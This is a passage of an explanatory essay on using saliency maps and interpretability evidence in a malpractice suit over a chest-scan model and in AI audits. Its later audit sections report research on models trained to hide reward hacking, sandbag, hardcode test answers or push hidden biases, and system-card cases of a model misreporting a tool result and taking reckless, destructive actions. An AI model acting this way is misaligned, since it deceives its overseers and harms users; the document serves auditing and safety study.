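The plaintiff's expert has the right snapshot and knows which tests her map must pass. The plaintiff's lawyer still has to put the results before a jury, and the hospital will try to exclude them. Much of this dispute happens before trial, while each side's expert has time to repeat the other's tests.

### Explanations made for a dispute

Researchers design most explanation tools for people who share a goal, such as engineers looking for a bug. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that these tools fail when the two sides want different things. Their example is a bank that must explain a refused loan. The bank has no reason to pick the explanation that would help the applicant challenge its decision, and it has plenty of explanations to pick from:

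- *The tool.* Four tools explained the same prediction by the same model. SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first of 12 inputs, while another tool gave the most to the ninth.
- *The settings and the result.* Some tools look for changes that would have reversed the decision. In a credit dataset with 20 inputs, more than 100 such explanations existed for each person.
- *The model.* Two models trained on diabetes data agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each.
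- *The reference data.* SHAP compares a person with other people. In a simple example, changing the comparison group moved almost all the credit from one input to the other.

None of this requires fraud, because each explanation is the genuine output of a respectable tool. The experiments used tables of data, but an expert working with an X-ray has similar freedom because they can choose the baseline.

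In the chest-scan case, each side controls some of these choices. The plaintiff's expert picks the tool, the settings and the baseline. The supplier picked the model long before the lawsuit and could have trained several equally accurate models and sold the one with the most reassuring maps.

But unlike a loan applicant, a party to a lawsuit can demand data, run the model and question the other side's expert under oath. Bordt and colleagues advise anyone who can run the model to ignore the other side's explanation and test the model directly, using tests they design themselves. The hospital should take that advice and answer a red corner by changing the marker and rerunning the model, rather than by offering a rival map with a blue corner. Bordt and colleagues also call the explanations useless once an examiner has this access. That seems too strong for an X-ray, since a map can still suggest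 which part to change.

### A protocol before the pictures

An expert can give up most of this freedom by writing down her method before she makes any pictures. The plaintiff's expert is too late to do this for her first map, which gave her the marker theory in the first place. She can still test the theory on new scans, under a protocol that sets out:

- the snapshot, identified by its hash, and the tool with all its settings, including the baseline and the score it explains;
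- how she will draw the scans, such as 200 at random from all those that version 1.0 scored in March 2025;
- what counts as a hit, such as more than half of the map's total weight, ignoring plus and minus signs, falling inside an outline of the marker that she draws beforehand;
- how she will scramble the copy of the model and remove the markers;
- which results would make her abandon the theory.

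Ideally, the two experts would agree on the protocol, since neither could easily disown it afterwards. If the plaintiff's lawyer doesn't want to reveal the protocol yet, the plaintiff's expert can send the hospital only its hash. When she later produces the protocol, the matching hash will prove that she hasn't changed it. If she does need to change it, for example because the software crops some of the markers, she should record what she changed, why, and whether she had already seen any results.

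Early disclosure makes the protocol useful to the other side. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26, a retained expert's report must include the facts or data she considered and the exhibits she will use. The report is normally due at least 90 days before trial. The rule protects drafts of the report but, according to the 2010 committee note, not the expert's testing or her notes about it. The hospital can therefore ask for every map she made.

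A lawyer could get around this by hiring a second expert who will never testify, because the other side usually can't find out what such a consultant knows. The consultant could make forty maps, and the lawyer could give the testifying expert only the settings that produced the reddest corner. She might then truthfully say she had made one map. But Rule 26 allows questions about facts, data and assumptions that the lawyer supplied and the expert used, so the hospital should ask her where the settings came from.

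### Access under a protective order

The hospital may need a court order as much as the plaintiff does, because its supplier may hold the only copy of the weights.

The supplier will probably object that the model is a trade secret. Dellefave (2026), a litigator who reviewed the AI chapter in the new edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, lists ways for a judge to deal with this. The judge can seal records, issue a protective order limiting who sees the material, or examine it in private. Private examination works well for a contract or a few pages of code, but a judge can't learn anything about a marker by reading eight million weights. Someone has to run the model, so the order should say how:

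- Named experts, none of whom works for a competitor, may use the model on a secure computer. Maps, scores and test results may leave the computer, but the weights may not.
- The experts may read the activations, switch off internal parts and scramble a copy of the model, not just submit scans.
- The supplier may not watch or record what an expert tries, since that would reveal her side's strategy.
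- Both sides get the same snapshot and the same scans, with the patients' names removed.

The plaintiff's expert should hand over her own code and random seeds on similar terms. If the supplier lets the hospital's expert use the model but refuses the plaintiff's, the judge would have good reason to exclude any picture the hospital made with it.

### The pretrial hearing

Before anyone shows jurors the map, the judge should decide whether they may see it. Dellefave suggests first identifying exactly what the parties are testing, which for an AI system could be the sensors, the algorithm, the training data or the whole system. With a saliency map, it could also be the tool that made the map or the expert's reading of the colours. A study showing that the chest-scan model is right 90% of the time is therefore no evidence that a map of the model is faithful. Dellefave also expects judges to consider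 AI systems one at a time, without a landmark case like those that settled the use of DNA evidence. If he is right, a ruling that admits integrated gradients for one model will be of limited help with the next.

The American Association for Justice, the largest group of plaintiffs' lawyers, asked in its comment on the draft rule for AI evidence, *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), how anyone could show that an algorithm uses reliable methods when even its developers can't explain it. It also predicted that judges in the same district would rule differently because some are more comfortable with technology than others. The plaintiff's expert can reasonably answer the first point by saying that she is trying to show only what one marker does, not explain the whole model. To demonstrate this, she could let the judge pick ten scans and watch her change the markers and rerun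 the model.

The plaintiff's lawyer should ask for separate rulings on the map and on each statement the expert plans to make. A judge might admit the scores of 0.12 and 0.61 but exclude the map, or allow the map only as an illustrative aid. Neither ruling would badly damage the plaintiff's case, since the scores are her best evidence.

The judge must also weigh the map's value against the danger of unfair prejudice. Dellefave expects this to be heavily contested because jurors tend to assume that computer output is true. Runyon, in *AI evidence in jury trials*, similarly writes that jurors are prone to treat AI output as factual. The results of experiments on jurors are more complicated.

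### How much pictures sway jurors

The best-known worry is about brain scans. In 2008 the psychologists McCabe and Castel found that people thought the reasoning in a science article made more sense if the article included a brain image. Other researchers struggled to repeat the result. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten experiments in which 1,971 people read an article claiming that brain scans can detect criminals. When the team combined its results with the original data, adding a brain image raised agreement by only 0.07 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.26 in the original study.

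Words had a clearer effect. In the same paper, the team repeated a study in which irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying, and found a combined effect of 0.40 on a seven-point scale. Judges should perhaps worry at least as much about an expert who says "integrated gradients" without explaining it as about the red corner.

Mock-trial studies support the same conclusion. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019) reviewed studies that compared mock jurors who heard an expert's testimony about a defendant's brain with others who heard the same testimony and saw a brain image. The image did not change verdicts or sentences in any of the studies, which had between 73 and 1,170 participants. The testimony itself sometimes had a large effect. In one study, mock jurors who heard evidence suggesting brain damage were 12 times less likely to choose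 the death penalty for a defendant described as dangerous.

Those were criminal cases, and the plaintiff's is civil. In a thesis on civil cases, Hafdahl found that mock jurors were more likely to side with the plaintiff when either party showed a brain image, and with the defence when the experts showed only graphs. If that pattern held here, the hospital might hurt its own case by showing its own map in response to the plaintiff's. But this is a single result, and Hafdahl had not expected it.

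A saliency map may also be more persuasive than a brain scan because jurors can understand it more easily. Michael and colleagues speculate that a picture of the frontal lobes means little more than an ink blot to someone who doesn't know what they do. But anyone can see when a saliency map highlights a letter in the corner of an X-ray instead of the lung. The Jury Expert's *The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (2013) explains that people tend to believe claims that come to mind easily, and "the computer looked at the wrong thing" is such a claim.

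Computer animations have had larger effects. *Computer-generated exhibits on trial* (Norris, 2012) describes an experiment by Kassin and Dunn about a man who had either fallen or jumped from a roof. An animation that matched the physical evidence helped mock jurors reach the right answer, but one that contradicted it led many to believe that a man who slipped could land 20 to 25 feet from the building.

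In *Technology on trial*, 238 students judged a fictitious murder case. An animation of the defendant's story multiplied the odds of acquittal by about five, which would raise a 20% chance of acquittal to about 56%. This happened whether or not other testimony supported the story. Because the comparison groups saw still pictures or no pictures, the result is a better argument against an animated map, in which the corner slowly turns red as the score falls, than against a still one.

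Pictures may also make a mistake look more obvious than it was. The University of Illinois reports a study of 117 students in which animations could double hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's warning that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an X-ray, jurors find it hard to excuse the doctor who missed it. A red corner could make the marker look like a flaw the hospital should have noticed, although nobody there had the map on the night of the diagnosis.

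Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company in the field, gives the figures for the study's 1,334 participants. When an AI had spotted the brain bleed, 72.9% found the radiologist liable, compared with 50.0% when the AI had also missed it. When the AI had spotted the bleed but participants learned that half of its positive findings were false alarms, 48.8% found the radiologist liable.

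AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports a follow-up in which mock jurors sided with the plaintiff less often if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. In *Hypothetical Courtroom*, a mock-trial study from Lynchburg, participants lost confidence in an expert when they learned that the expert had used AI. So people respond to a computer's error rate and to how experts used it, rather than simply believing whatever it produces.

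These experiments tested an AI's diagnosis or an expert's use of AI, not a picture of a model's internals. Norris (2014), in *The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making*, also notes that mock jurors know their verdict has no consequences, and that experiments leave out most of a trial, including cross-examination. The research gives a judge little reason to exclude a still map just because it is vivid, but more reason to exclude one that conflicts with the test results, since Kassin and Dunn's participants misjudged what happened when the animation contradicted the evidence.

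### Direct examination

The plaintiff's lawyer should have the expert describe the rerun before showing the map. Jurors will then know what she tested and be less likely to treat the red corner as the discovery itself. In the sample below, the map is Exhibit 12.

| Lawyer's question | Expert's answer | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Which model did you examine? | "Version 1.0. Its hash matches the hospital's log, and it gave her scan the same score, 0.12." | The right model |
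| What happened when you changed the marker? | "I replaced it with another hospital's marker and left the rest of the scan alone. Her score rose to 0.61." | A fact about the model, without the map |
| How did you make Exhibit 12? | "I ran a tool called integrated gradients. It estimates how much each part of the scan moved the score, compared with a black image." | How the tool works |
| Does the exhibit fairly and accurately represent what the tool produced? | "Yes. I ran it twice and the numbers matched." | Accuracy to the tool |
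| Does it fairly and accurately illustrate your opinion? | "Yes, for the corner. I have no opinion about the faint colours over her heart." | Accuracy to the opinion |
| Would the tool colour the corner red whatever the model had learned? | "Usually not. I tested that on 200 other scans, using a scrambled copy of the model." | Accuracy to the model, but only that the map depends on its training |
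| Does the exhibit show how the model reached its score? | "No. It shows where to look. I relied on the rerun to decide whether the marker mattered." | The limits of the map |

If the lawyer stopped after the fifth question, the map could still serve as an illustrative aid. In *People v. Duenas* (2012), which Plaintiff Magazine's *Game changer* discusses, California's highest court approved an animation on the same ground as in *Serge*. To offer the map as proof about the model, the lawyer also needs the rerun and the control.

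The fifth answer is honest only if the expert also tells jurors that the map came first and that the rerun settled her opinion.

In a criminal case, prosecutors should call the person who ran the tool. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules notes that under *Smith v. Arizona*, the prosecution cannot introduce some forensic reports through an expert who had no part in making them. Many lower courts have read the decision to also bar such an expert from relying on the report.

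### What the 200 scans prove

Suppose the expert follows her protocol and gets these results:

| Test on 200 randomly drawn scans | Scans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The marker takes most of the map's weight, using version 1.0 | 164 | 82% |
| The marker takes most of the map's weight, using the scrambled copy | 22 | 11% |
| Removing the marker changes version 1.0's diagnosis | 31 | 15.5% |

She can testify that "the map depends on what the model learned". If the tool only highlighted white letters, the first two figures would be similar. Chance in drawing the scans can't explain the gap, because with a sample of this size the true figures would typically lie between about 76% and 87% for the trained model and between about 7% and 16% for the copy. She should still scramble several copies, in case the first was unusual.

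She can't testify that "the marker caused the missed diagnoses", because removing it changed the diagnosis in only 31 of the 200 scans. At least 133 of the 164 scans whose maps highlighted the marker, or 81%, kept the same diagnosis. A map that puts most of its weight on the marker is therefore poor evidence that the marker decided the diagnosis.

Some of the 31 changes may have corrected a wrong diagnosis, but others may have introduced one. Most of the 200 patients probably never had a missed diagnosis, since the expert drew their scans at random. To make a claim about missed diagnoses, she would need a sample of patients who had pneumonia but scored below the cut-off. If replacing the marker pushed 12 out of 40 such patients above the cut-off, she could say that the marker determined the diagnosis for those 12.

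The hospital shouldn't overstate the 15.5% figure. A score could rise from 0.12 to 0.45 without changing the diagnosis, so the marker may affect many more scores than diagnoses. The expert should report how far each score moved and run the usual comparison with other patches of the same size.

If the hospital's lawyer argues that a 15.5% chance falls far short of "more likely than not", the expert can point to her test of the plaintiff's own scan. She can say, "In version 1.0, replacing this marker raised the plaintiff's score from 0.12 to 0.61, which is above the cut-off of 0.50." That remains true however rarely the marker changes other patients' diagnoses. The objection would be serious if nobody could test the plaintiff's scan. The expert's answer would be stronger if she had tried markers from several hospitals and reported every result, since one unusual marker might have raised the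 score by itself.

The rerun proves only that the marker changed the model's score. The plaintiff must use other evidence to show that the hospital would have called her back and that earlier treatment would have helped.

### Cross-examination

The hospital's lawyer should first find out how much choice the expert had over tools and settings. In the control, the marker took most of the weight in 11% of the maps even though the model was scrambled. If an expert tries 20 combinations of tools and settings on one scan, and each has an independent 11% chance of producing a red corner by accident, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. The true figure would be lower because similar settings tend to give similar maps, but a single red corner chosen from 20 maps is still weak evidence.

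| Lawyer's question | Honest answer | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| How many maps of her scan did you make? | "Twelve, with three tools." | Shows how many she could choose from |
| In how many was the corner the brightest part? | "Nine. All twelve are in my report." | Shows whether the exhibit is typical |
| Who chose the black baseline? | "I did. I chose it before I ran the 200 scans, but after I had seen her map." | Separates the planned test from the earlier exploration |
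| When you removed the marker from the 200 scans, how many diagnoses stayed the same? | "169." | Limits the claim about other patients |
| So a red corner doesn't prove that the marker changed a diagnosis? | "Not by itself. That's why I reran her scan." | Separates the map from the rerun |

An expert who followed a protocol can answer these questions without much damage, but one who picked the best of forty maps would have to reveal the other thirty-nine or risk lying under oath. The hospital can check the expert's answers against the dates on her files and the computer's record of each run. Its own expert can run every reasonable combination of settings and show jurors all the maps side by side.

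There is some evidence that such challenges work. According to Michael and colleagues, McCabe and other researchers found in 2011 that written evidence from a brain-scan lie detector led to more guilty verdicts, but had less influence when someone questioned its validity.

The plaintiff's lawyer can ask the hospital's expert similar questions. If her map shows a blue corner, the lawyer should ask which version she used, which score the map explains and whether the software cropped the marker. Most importantly, the lawyer should ask whether she replaced the marker and reran version 1.0. If she didn't, she can't dispute the 0.61 from her own knowledge. If she did and got 0.13, the two experts must explain why their edits gave such different results, and jurors will learn more from that explanation than from comparing the maps' colours.

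Some judges also let jurors question witnesses, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has proposed safeguards for this practice. Jurors' questions could help when a picture is unfamiliar, because a question might reveal that the juror thinks the red patch is diseased tissue.

### The limiting instruction

When evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, Federal Rule of Evidence 105 requires the judge, if a party asks, to tell jurors how they may use it. The trial judge in *Commonwealth v. Serge* gave a detailed instruction just before jurors saw the animation of the shooting. *Animation Jury Instruction* reproduces it in full. The judge told jurors that the animation only illustrated two experts' opinions, that it was no different from a witness's series of sketches, and that they "should not confuse art with reality". He also explained that the computer had made no scientific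 calculations.

A lawyer can't copy that instruction for a saliency map, because the last statement would be false. If the judge allows Exhibit 12 only as an aid, a better version would be:

> "This picture illustrates the expert's opinion that the marker lowered the patient's score. Software calculated the colours. The picture is not a photograph of the model's reasoning, and it is not evidence. Use the testimony and the test results to decide whether the marker mattered."

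If the judge admits the map as substantive evidence, jurors need different guidance:

> "You may consider this picture as evidence that the model's score for this patient depended on the marker. You may not use it to decide why the model gave any other patient a particular score. You may not draw conclusions from coloured areas that no witness explained."

The judge should give the instruction before the map appears and repeat it at the end of the trial. Its effect is uncertain. The study of the missed brain bleed suggests that a specific error rate can change people's judgments, so telling jurors about the 133 unchanged diagnoses may help them more than a general warning not to trust the colours. Judges are usually reluctant to comment on the strength of evidence, but the parties could agree on the figures and have the judge read them out.

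The expert could also change the exhibit. If she has tested only the marker, she could grey out the rest of the map so that jurors don't wonder about the faint colours over the heart, but this would make the corner stand out even more and hide whatever else the tool highlighted. It would be fairer to show the full map beside the one from the scrambled copy, on the same colour scale, with the scores of 0.12 and 0.61 printed underneath.

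## Using the same pictures in an audit

Suppose nobody has sued, and the hospital hires an outside firm to find out whether side markers affect its chest-scan model. The firm has the same map with the red corner, but it doesn't have to lay a foundation or satisfy Rule 702, because an audit has no judge, jury or rules of evidence. Its report goes to the hospital's board and perhaps to a regulator.

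An auditor who doubts the map can usually load the model and rerun the method. The audit's conclusion also covers more than one night. Removing the marker changed only 31 of 200 diagnoses. That rate is the main result for an auditor, but it hardly mattered to the plaintiff, who had to show why her own scan scored 0.12.

An audit of all of 2025 would have to cover three versions of the software. A map made with version 1.0 is no evidence about the last months of the year, when version 1.2 cropped the markers out.

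An audit also has no opposing party to cross-examine the auditor, and the company being audited usually pays the auditor. An auditor who made forty maps and printed one may never have to disclose the others unless a professional standard requires it.

### What "present fairly" rests on

Financial auditors use wording similar to the courtroom test. When they are satisfied with an American company's accounts, they write that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position, in conformity with generally accepted accounting principles. Both phrases allow for small errors. But auditors check accounts against published rules, which they name in their opinion, whereas a witness checks a photograph against memory.

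| What the opinion needs | Accounts of a listed American company | Pictures of a model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| A standard for the thing under audit | Accounting principles define revenue, debt and so on | No agreed definition of what a saliency map or circuit diagram must show |
| Rules on evidence | The auditor needs enough evidence, and it must be relevant and reliable | Researchers recommend controls and interventions, but no general standard requires them |
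| A threshold of materiality | An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important | No agreed threshold |
| Oversight of auditors | A public board, created in 2002, writes auditing standards and inspects firms | No equivalent |

Some of the rules on evidence would transfer easily. Auditing standards generally treat evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence the company supplies. They also recognise "reperformance", in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure the company has carried out. Rerunning a saliency tool is a kind of reperformance, though it confirms only that the map is a true copy of the tool's output.

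The hospital and its auditor could also agree on a materiality threshold for the model's behaviour. For example, they could treat a marker effect as material if it changes the diagnosis of more than 1% of patients. A threshold for a circuit diagram is much harder to set, because the diagram's faithfulness score depends on the ablation method and a very different diagram may score just as well.

Even detailed standards don't settle every case. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), expert accountants testified that a vending machine company's accounts had followed professional standards. A federal appeals court still upheld the auditors' convictions, because jurors could ask whether the accounts as a whole were fair. Similarly, an AI auditor could run every recommended test and still publish a misleading picture.

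### Audits that search for hidden behaviour

In most published audits of models' internals, the auditors try to discover whether a model has some unknown fault, rather than starting with a claim to verify, such as the marker theory.

In 2025 a team led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the program that graded its answers, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts through an interface, failed.

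The successful teams combined sparse autoencoders with unusual prompts and searches of the training data. Internal features helped them decide where to look, but they could check their ideas against the training documents and the model's answers. The experiment is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but it can't show how much the internal evidence contributed, because the teams that had the weights also had the training data.

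In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons easier to repeat. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, and needed no access to the audited model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were easier to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

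Internal evidence did help in some cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 when it could also see the model's features. Features related to AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers provided the evidence of bias. But two of the tools that used only prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

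An auditor can also have the right clue and miss its meaning. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The model's features were related to competitive programming, but the auditing agent asked it general questions about puzzles and code.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave human auditors a harder problem. One team prepared five models. Some sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities during tests, while others only had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to tell them apart. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are small classifiers that check the activations for signs of deception. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also retrain the models.

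The auditors misjudged most of the models in both phases. Probes were more promising than reading transcripts, but harmless behaviors set off false alarms. The auditors also had trouble interpreting and validating the probe results, so they could not rely on them. Their most useful method was to train each model briefly on a correct answer and see whether its performance jumped. This method intervenes on the model instead of producing a picture of its internals.

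To win the game, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any harmless model was. A referee also had to rate the legibility of the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7. An auditing profession could adopt similar standards of evidence, although the scores in this game came from one team's work on a few models.

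Low success rates also make a clean report weaker evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose half of all models had a hidden behaviour, and an auditor found it 58% of the time and never raised a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that the model had a hidden behaviour would still be (0.5 × 0.42) ÷ (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5), or about 30%. The average success rate on the hardest models in *AuditBench* was 22.2%, which would raise that chance to about 44%.

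### Interpretability in system cards

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and the safety tests they ran. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which part of the conclusion relied on an attribution graph. Researchers gave the model a maths problem and a faulty tool. The correct answer was 491, but the tool returned 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491.

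Some of the active features were related to bugs and deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model had misreported the result to deceive. Their attribution graph showed two competing routes to the answer. One started from the tool's result and included a feature for numbers ending in 92. The other, which was stronger, started from an answer the model had already computed while reading the question and included a feature for numbers ending in 91. The researchers concluded that the model had used its earlier calculation and had not inserted the number to deceive anyone.

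The published drawing is a simplified schematic of that graph, and the account of the episode describes no intervention to confirm it. An outside auditor should suppress the "ends in 91" feature and see whether the model then outputs 492.

However, features related to deception became active after the model gave its answer. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, and its descriptions mentioned a deceptive response. When they had the model write the user's next message, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concluded that the model recognised the discrepancy after creating it.

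This evidence is less independent than it looks. The researchers made the activation oracle by further training an early version of Opus 4.6, so the oracle and the audited model may share errors, like the two X-rays in *Carlson v. Benton*.

For two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the central claim depends on internal evidence. In their June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. The actions can be seen in a transcript, but the awareness is inferred from the model's internal activity. Before signing such a statement, an auditor should ask what the researchers measured, in how many transcripts, and how often the same internal activity appeared during harmless actions.

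Pictures of a model's internals had a smaller role in deciding whether to release it. One question about Opus 4.6 was whether it could carry out dangerous autonomous AI research. It had roughly reached the benchmark scores that would once have settled that question, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions of its abilities and a survey of employees.

Outside testers had little time. The UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing an early snapshot for attempts to sabotage safety research, and found none. Apollo Research received two early snapshots in late January, and Anthropic published the card in February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested, and Apollo asked readers not to treat its work as evidence either way. Financial auditors call this a disclaimer of opinion, which they issue when they cannot get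 enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

### A proposal for shared standards

Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop the missing standards themselves, on a public platform with three functions:

- *Continuous review.* Researchers would post replications, negative results and small corrections that don't fit in a paper, and others could comment at any time.
- *Guidelines.* Users would propose rules, such as a particular control for circuit diagrams, and debate them with evidence. Professional auditors could then adopt the ones that hold up.
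- *Source tracking.* Each claim would link to the specific experiments, plots and assumptions behind it. If one of these turned out to be wrong, software would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it.

Source tracking would suit the chest-scan model. The claim that markers change diagnoses depends on the hash of the weights, the hospital's logs and the method of editing the scans. If the logs turned out to have recorded the wrong hash, a reader could see at once which maps and results were in doubt.

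Lan and colleagues illustrate their approach with an imaginary study of a language model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. The study uses activation patching to identify which parts of the model are responsible. The auditors record the exact model, inspect the data and reproduce the main plots on new examples. They find no apparent problem until they check how the study measured success.

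The study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When the auditors instead subtract the model's raw score for "non-urgent" from its raw score for "urgent", several parts of the model that had seemed important have almost no effect on the result. A model turns raw scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to each score and dividing each result by the total, so the probability of "urgent" also depends on the scores of all the other words.

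| | Raw score for "urgent" | Raw score for "non-urgent" | Raw score for an unrelated word | Probability of "urgent" | "Urgent" minus "non-urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before patching | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9% | −1 |
| After patching | 1 | 2 | 0 | 24% | −1 |

The probability of "urgent" has almost tripled, but only because the unrelated word became less likely. "Non-urgent" is still more likely than "urgent" by the same margin. In the example, the auditors decide that doctors can't use the study until the researchers repeat it with a better measure. Reproducing the plots would not have exposed the problem, because they accurately showed the quantity the researchers had chosen, which was the wrong one.

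Lan and colleagues also list warning signs for auditors, including attractive pictures that nobody has tested with a randomised control and studies that rely mainly on people's subjective ratings.

They answer five objections. The first is that if changing a model's internals improves its behaviour, nobody needs a standard for explaining why. They reply that someone still has to define "improves" and test it under realistic conditions. Another objection is that standards would discourage new methods, and they answer that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. They respond similarly to the objection that good practice is hard to define, proposing to require basic checks and report uncertainty where a check is impossible.

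The other two objections are that the field is too young for standards and that its methods change too quickly. Lan and colleagues reply that early drafts would reveal disagreements, and that general approaches such as activation patching will last. The first reply is more convincing. Attribution graphs date from 2025, and researchers were already replacing parts of the method in 2026, so a detailed rule for drawing them could soon be out of date. A rule about reporting would last longer. Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology, a 2001 standard that lists what researchers must report about experiments that measure gene activity.

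The proposal has no established community of users yet, and it leaves open who would govern the guidelines, who would enforce them and how to test the largest models thoroughly. Lan and colleagues also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is right, which was also the lesson of *Simon*.

### Who has to use an outside auditor

Six companies have promised to hire one by the end of 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the September agreement with the White House as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

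| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| The appointment of an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A public timetable for introducing technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum in-house standards for these controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by an independent committee of the board (an aim, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

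A company could meet the second commitment by signing a contract. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five commitments specifies what evidence the auditors need or whether they may inspect a model's weights. The minimum standards are also internal, so each company could write its own.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could test much of that with access logs and simulated attacks. Pictures of a model's internals might help explain an incident but would be a poor substitute for the logs.

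New York City already requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, which requires only the tool's outputs. In the European Union, signatories to the code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models commit to using independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

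Published rules rarely mention evidence from inside a model. Lan and colleagues find that regulators require transparency but leave the method open. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, but it does not specify how much transparency is enough. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2025 draft guidance on medical AI calls for clear interpretation but does not specify a test of the model's internals.

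The AI Act's assessment procedure for some high-risk systems lets an outside assessor ask to examine the trained model and its parameters, but only if that is necessary and all other reasonable ways of checking compliance have proved insufficient. The procedure doesn't specify what kind of map or diagram of the model's internals would count as good evidence.

### An audit finding for the chest-scan model

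The hospital's auditor has no standard to cite, so they have to state each part of the finding in full. Suppose version 1.0 scored 24,000 scans between January and May 2025. Before testing, the auditor and the hospital agreed on the 1% threshold for a material effect.

| Part of the finding | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | "From 1 January to 31 May 2025, the style of the side marker had a material effect on the model's diagnoses." |
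| Snapshot | "Version 1.0. The hash of the weights matched the hospital's logs throughout the period, and 500 logged scores matched on rerunning." |
| Method | "We drew 2,000 scans at random, replaced each marker with another hospital's style and counted the scores that crossed the 0.50 cut-off." |
| Controls | "We replaced each marker with a fresh copy in its original style, and separately altered a patch of the same size elsewhere on the scan." |
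| Result | "The new style changed 290 diagnoses (14.5%). The fresh copy changed 3, and altering another patch changed 12." |
| Limits | "We tested one replacement style. We did not determine which diagnoses were medically correct or how the model uses the marker. The finding does not cover later versions." |

Sampling chance can't explain the result. The true rate is probably between 13% and 16%, far above the threshold, so the new style would have changed roughly 3,100 to 3,900 of the 24,000 diagnoses. The fresh copies show that the editing itself had little effect.

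The saliency map doesn't appear in the table. The auditor could print it in an appendix, with a note that the idea for the test came from the map but the finding doesn't depend on the map. The working papers should contain every map the auditor made.

To report on the whole year, the auditor would repeat the test on version 1.1. For version 1.2, the auditor would only need to confirm that the software cropped every marker out of the scans before they reached the model. If some markers survived the cropping, those scans would need a separate test.
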